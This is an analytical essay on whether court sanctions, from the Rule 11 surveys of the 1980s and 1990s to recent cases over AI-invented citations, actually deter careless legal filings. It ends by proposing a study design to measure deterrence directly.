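American judges were penalising careless filings under Rule 11 long before chatbots existed. The Supreme Court made sanctions for breaching the rule mandatory in 1983, then returned them to the judge's discretion in 1993. Surveys from both periods give some idea of how lawyers responded. The evidence on AI cases is weaker because it comes almost entirely from people who were caught.

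### Rule 11 when sanctions were mandatory

Judges hardly used Rule 11 in its first four decades. As Rodriguez explains, lawyers broke the 1938 version only if they acted in bad faith. The 1983 version required a reasonable inquiry before filing and obliged judges to sanction anyone who had not made one.

Sanctions then became far more common. Kritzer and Zemans, in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation* (1993), cite a count of published decisions in which judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions: three cases between 1938 and 1976, and 379 between 1983 and 1989. Published decisions are a poor sample, though, since ten federal districts produced 58% of the opinions on the rule.

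More sanctions don't necessarily reduce bad filings. In November 1989 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all 751 federal trial judges, and 583 replied. Its final report, *Rule 11* (1991), says that 80% thought the rule's overall effect was positive. About 40% thought groundless litigation had decreased since 1983, and few thought it had increased.

Most of the judges considered the rule slightly to moderately effective at deterring groundless filings, and only about one in ten called it very effective. They thought prompt rulings on motions to dismiss and informal admonitions both worked better. These were impressions, and every federal court had adopted the new rule at once, so the judges could not compare their courts with one that lacked it.

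### What lawyers did before filing

Judges can't see the claims that lawyers decide not to file, so in spring 1991 Lawrence Marshall, Herbert Kritzer and Frances Kahn Zemans sent questionnaires to 4,496 lawyers who had handled federal cases in 11 districts. Of these, 3,358 replied. The main results appeared in 1992, and a later article by Kritzer and Zemans covers the 2,421 respondents who practised mainly in one of those districts.

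| Experience in the previous 12 months | Share of lawyers |
|---|---|
| Worked on a case in which a judge imposed Rule 11 sanctions | 7.7% |
| Worked on a case with a formal request for sanctions but no sanction | 23.3% |
| Worked on a case in which someone raised the rule in court, without a formal request | 23.6% |
| Worked on a case in which one side raised the rule only outside court | 34.3% |
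| Changed what they did because of the rule, though nobody had mentioned it | 29.7% |
| Declined a client, or advised against a case, mainly because of the rule | 18.3% |

For every lawyer who had worked on a case that ended in a sanction, nearly four had changed their conduct in anticipation of one. Counting only sanctions would therefore leave out most of the rule's effect.

It is harder to say whether the effect was good, because the question covered several kinds of change. It gave extra research, which the rule was meant to encourage, as one example. It also listed dropping a claim, holding back a document and filing in state court instead, which only takes the same case to a different judge. The 29.7% is therefore not the share of lawyers who investigated more before filing.

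The 18.3% also combines different responses. It includes lawyers who advised a client against a lawsuit they thought had some merit, which is the clearest sign of overdeterrence, but also those who turned down a client or recommended a settlement, perhaps because the case was weak. So at most 18.3% had talked a client out of a suit with some merit because of the rule, though even half that share would be a substantial harm.

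A larger share of lawyers changed their conduct in districts where sanctions were more common. In the district that includes Chicago, 11.5% had worked on a case with a sanction and 39.5% had changed their conduct. In Montana, the shares were 3.7% and 22.5%. Across the 11 districts, the correlation between the two shares is about 0.63. The correlation between sanctions and turning away cases is only about 0.1.

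That is roughly the pattern one would hope to see if a penalty made lawyers more careful without scaring them off. But there were only 11 districts, and lawyers in big cities differ from those in Montana in many other ways. The differences in changed conduct between individual districts were no longer statistically significant once Kritzer and Zemans allowed for circuit, city size and kind of practice.

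### How much side litigation followed

Critics complained that mandatory sanctions had led to further litigation over how lawyers had behaved in the original cases. To measure how common this was, the Center's researchers searched the computerised records of five federal districts. They estimated that Rule 11 came up in 2.0% to 3.1% of cases within about two to three years of filing.

Sanctions proceedings in the five districts did not overwhelm the courts, but they took a lot of work for the number of sanctions imposed. Lawyers and judges started 1,264 proceedings. Judges had ruled on 769 of them when the researchers collected their data, and had imposed sanctions in 205. The accused side filed papers in opposition 854 times, and judges held 250 hearings and wrote 827 pages of opinions on the rule.

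Half the judges in the Federal Judicial Center's survey said the rule also made relations between opposing lawyers more hostile, and 38% said at least half of the requests for sanctions were groundless. *FJC Directions 2* reports that 20% thought the rule impeded settlement more often than it helped, while 11% thought it helped more often.

The burden of Rule 11 fell unevenly, with about three-quarters of the sanctions imposed on the plaintiff's side. In four of the five districts, Rule 11 activity was at least roughly twice as common in civil rights cases as in contract cases. Civil rights lawyers often ask courts to change the law, so they had particular reason to fear that a judge would mistake a bold argument for a groundless one. A penalty for citing cases that don't exist should cause much less of this trouble, because a court can look up whether a case exists.

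Enforcement under the 1983 rule also relied much more on opponents than enforcement in AI cases does. Opponents started about 95% of the proceedings in the five districts, and 82% of the sanctions included a payment to the other side. In the AI cases on Rodriguez's list, judges started most of the proceedings and usually kept any fine for the court. A lawyer who skipped the research in 1988 faced an opponent who could gain money by noticing, which may be one reason so many lawyers changed their conduct without a warning.

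### What happened when the rule became weaker

The 1993 amendments made sanctions discretionary, added the 21-day safe harbour and made it harder for opponents to recover fees. If mandatory sanctions had been deterring a lot of groundless litigation, such litigation should have increased after the amendments.

The Center asked about this in two later surveys. About a year and a half after the change, Shapard, Cort and colleagues questioned judges and lawyers for *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (1995). Rauma and Willging received replies from 278 of 400 judges for *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges’ Experiences and Views* (2005). The table's last column covers only the judges who took office before 1992 and so had experience of the old rule.

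| Groundless litigation compared with before the 1993 change | Judges, 1995 | Defendants' lawyers, 1995 | Longer-serving judges, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger problem | 9% | 10% | 7% |
| Same | 68% | 53% | 48% |
| Smaller problem | 14% | 12% | 25% |
| Never a problem | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| Can't say | 6% | 20% | 11% |

Most defendants' lawyers saw no increase in groundless claims, even though they have to answer such claims and would be quick to complain about them. Meanwhile, 45% of the longer-serving judges told Rauma and Willging that the safe harbour had reduced Rule 11 activity on their dockets, and only 5% said activity had increased.

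So lawyers and judges apparently used Rule 11 less, without a noticeable rise in the conduct it was meant to prevent. The simplest explanation is that mandatory sanctions had deterred lawyers little more than discretionary ones do. But lawyers may also have kept habits they formed in the 1980s, and judges could still punish lawyers in other ways. Shapard and colleagues note that large majorities wanted to keep Rule 11 in some form, which suggests many thought the problem was small partly because the rule existed.

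These surveys are better evidence about mandatory penalties than about penalties in general, because no court went without sanctions altogether. What counts as "groundless litigation" is also partly a matter of opinion. A lawyer deciding whether to file a weak claim usually knows that it is weak, while a careless user of AI may not know that anything is wrong. The closest parallel to checking an AI draft is the extra research that some lawyers did after 1983, and the later surveys don't show whether they stopped.

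### Bar discipline

State regulators can take away a lawyer's licence, which should frighten lawyers more than a fine, but they seldom discipline lawyers publicly at all. The American Bar Association's survey of disciplinary agencies for 2018 counted about 2,900 lawyers who received public discipline, roughly one in 400. Agencies receive tens of thousands of complaints a year, so only a few in every hundred lead to public discipline.

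The few per cent of complaints that end in discipline don't show how likely misconduct is to be punished. Many complaints are about fees, rudeness or a lost case, and would not justify discipline even if true. Much misconduct also never leads to a complaint, especially when the client doesn't understand what went wrong.

Discipline also tends to be slow and private. A contested case can easily take more than a year. In most states, a complaint stays confidential unless the regulator brings formal charges, and minor cases can end in a private warning. Leslie Levin, a law professor who studies the legal profession, argued in 2007 for much less secrecy, mainly for the public's sake. Secrecy also weakens general deterrence, because other lawyers can't learn from a penalty they never hear about.

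The secrecy is less of a problem in AI cases, because a judge has usually described the lapse in a public order before the regulator hears of it. Courts also seem to involve regulators more than they used to. In the five districts of the 1991 study, only one of the 205 sanctions led to disciplinary proceedings and a suspension. In October 2026, about a fifth of the American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database were flagged for a professional sanction. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a referral doesn't always lead to discipline.

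Reoffending rates would be weak evidence of how well discipline works, because suspended lawyers can't file briefs and some never return to practice. A low rate could mean that suspension taught lawyers to check their work, or only that it kept them out of court.

### How fast AI cases have grown

The 587 American decisions involving lawyers in Charlotin's database on 10 October 2026 are mostly recent.

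| Year of decision | American decisions involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

The number of decisions rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If decisions continued at the pace so far in 2026, the year would end with about 465, a little over twice the 2025 total. Growth would still be rapid, but much slower than before.

The worldwide total, which includes self-represented litigants, also suggests a slowdown. A copy of the database from 30 May 2026 has 1,522 cases. The total then grew by about five a day until 10 October, and by about 3.4 a day from then until 23 November. Deterrence could explain this, but so could better tools or judges tiring of writing about fake cases.

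Changes in how people find the cases also affect the count. Of the 50 most recent entries in the May copy of Charlotin's database, which cover 11 days, 22 credit an outside source, and 12 of those name the same person. Without that person's contributions, part of the apparent trend might disappear. The early figures are probably too low as well, since Charlotin began collecting only in April 2025 and had to search backwards for older decisions.

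### Does the growth prove that sanctions failed?

Rodriguez thinks the present system has failed to deter lawyers. He collected 50 federal cases in which judges considered Rule 11 sanctions over material that AI had apparently invented, and found that they imposed sanctions in more than 40 instances. He points out that the number of cases kept rising after *Mata* and that judges have begun to despair. One judge wrote in *Mid Central Operating Engineers v. HoosierVac* (2025) that penalties on other lawyers "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent".

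His explanation draws on a standard theory in which deterrence depends on how certain, severe and swift a punishment is. Lawyers save time and money by skipping the check, and he thinks the courts' penalties are too light and inconsistent to outweigh those savings.

In his cases, many judges sanctioned lawyers who had simply failed to check AI output. This disproves a prediction by Jessica Gunder, a law professor he quotes, who argued in 2024 that Rule 11 was "no match for generative AI" and expected judges to sanction only lawyers who had lied or ignored obvious facts.

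But a list of lawyers who got caught can't show how many others the sanctions deterred. If *Mata* had persuaded nine in ten careless lawyers to look up their cases, everyone on Rodriguez's list would still come from the remaining tenth. The judge in *HoosierVac* had the same problem, because nothing would have looked wrong in the briefs of lawyers who had been deterred.

The number of recorded cases depends on several things besides how many lawyers check. Let A be the number of briefs that lawyers draft with AI and s the share they leave unchecked. As before, q is the chance that an unchecked brief contains a fake case and p the chance that a court catches it. If r is the chance that the resulting decision ends up in the database, the expected count is

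A · s · q · p · r

Sanctions are meant to reduce s, but everything else in the formula probably increased between 2024 and 2025. More lawyers used AI, continuing a rapid rise. The share using it in the American Bar Association's technology surveys had already gone from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Liu and colleagues found that the free version of ChatGPT got more citations wrong in late 2025 than in mid-2024. Judges and opponents knew what to look for, and Charlotin was searching for the judges' decisions.

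Small changes in the assumptions reverse the conclusion. Suppose that between 2024 and 2025 AI drafting doubled, the chance of a fake case doubled, and fake cases became five times as likely to end up in the database. If lawyers had checked as often as before, the count would have risen twentyfold. It rose only about fifteenfold, so the share of unchecked briefs must have fallen by about a quarter. If fake cases instead became only three times as likely to end up there, the count should have risen twelvefold, so the share of unchecked briefs must have risen by almost a quarter.

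Nobody knows whether sanctions are working. The 207 decisions are consistent with either answer, because they don't show how many briefs were drafted with AI, what share of those lawyers checked, or why they checked them.

Rodriguez's claim is easier to defend if he means only that sanctions deter too little. Three years after *Mata*, hundreds of American lawyers a year still end up in the database for a lapse that a $50 lookup would usually have prevented, and the typical fine is far below the break-even sanction in the running example. Both points hold whatever the trend, and together they make a reasonable case for better detection and clearer duties. They don't support the claim that past sanctions achieved nothing.

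### Do people reoffend after a sanction?

The best evidence that penalties fail would probably be lawyers who reoffend after being penalised, because they can't plead ignorance. The lawyer in *HoosierVac* filed invented citations three times, but he seems to have done so before receiving any penalty. Several lawyers described earlier also seem to have reoffended before being penalised. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer filed more fakes after the judge had ordered him to explain the first ones, and in *Withers*, one of the drafters did it again two months after apologising at a hearing.

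These cases suggest that a warning or an embarrassing hearing isn't always enough to change behaviour. The May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database includes a similar case of a self-represented litigant in New Mexico, with the outcome recorded as "Warning (again)". We can learn much less from these cases about what a fine or suspension would have done.

A rough calculation can estimate how many lawyers would be sanctioned again if a first penalty did not change their behaviour. In the running example, each unchecked brief has a 1% chance of leading to a sanction. A lawyer who went on filing 50 unchecked briefs a year would have about a 40% chance of another sanction within a year, and one who filed ten would have about a 10% chance. At those rates, between about 20 and 90 of the lawyers in the 221 American decisions from 2024 and 2025 would be sanctioned again within a year.

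Someone could compare this with the real number by opening the decisions and matching the lawyers' names, since the database's main table lists cases rather than lawyers. The table marks some entries with a "(2)", but that may only mean the judge ruled twice on the same lapse.

Finding very few repeat offenders would be encouraging but not conclusive. If courts catch only 1% of bad briefs instead of 5%, even a lawyer who files 50 unchecked briefs a year has only about a 10% chance of being caught again. But judges may watch known offenders more closely, which would make repeat offences look more common than they are.

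Courts had trouble tracking repeat offenders long before lawyers used AI. In 2005, 11% of the judges who answered Rauma and Willging's survey had come across a lawyer with three or more Rule 11 violations in their district, and another 12% couldn't say whether they had. Congress was then considering a bill that would have suspended such lawyers from the district's federal court for a year. Almost half the judges said their court would need a new database to count earlier violations, and only 4% thought counting them would take little or no extra effort. Forty percent expected the scheme's cost to exceed its deterrent value, while 25% expected the reverse.

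### Comparing courts before and after a change

A better test would randomly sample briefs filed before and after a new rule or a well-publicised sanction, rather than rely on cases in which lawyers were caught. Researchers could screen the briefs with software and have someone confirm each suspected fake citation. They could then compare the change in the rate of fakes with the change in a similar court that had no new rule. Better chatbots and wider AI use would affect both courts, so a difference between them would be easier to attribute to the rule.

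Recent reforms offer good opportunities to test whether new rules change lawyers' behaviour. In June 2026, Florida began requiring filers to promise that the authorities they cite exist, so researchers could compare filings in its state courts with those in a neighbouring state. In New York, individual judges decide whether to apply the model rule on AI, which might let researchers compare judges within one courthouse. However, the judges who adopt the rule may be those who have seen the most fake citations, so the filings they receive could improve or worsen for reasons other than the rule.

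Researchers would need large samples because most briefs contain no fakes. Suppose 2% of briefs contain one and the new rule halves that share. Researchers would need about 2,300 briefs from before the rule and 2,300 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Adding a comparison court would bring the total to more than 20,000. If Claude Code screened the briefs and raised false alarms as often as in the earlier example, clearing those alarms would cost roughly $210,000, about equal to the harm done by 21 bad briefs.

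Such a study could still miss part of the effect. When Judge Manasco removed three lawyers from the Butler Snow case in Alabama, lawyers across the country read about it, and some presumably started checking, including lawyers in whichever district the researchers chose for comparison. The study would then measure only the extra effect of practising near the judge who imposed the penalty. It also couldn't distinguish lawyers who now check AI drafts from those who have stopped using AI. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask lawyers what they changed, as Marshall, Kritzer and Zemans did in 1991, preferably with separate questions about checking more and about giving up useful work.
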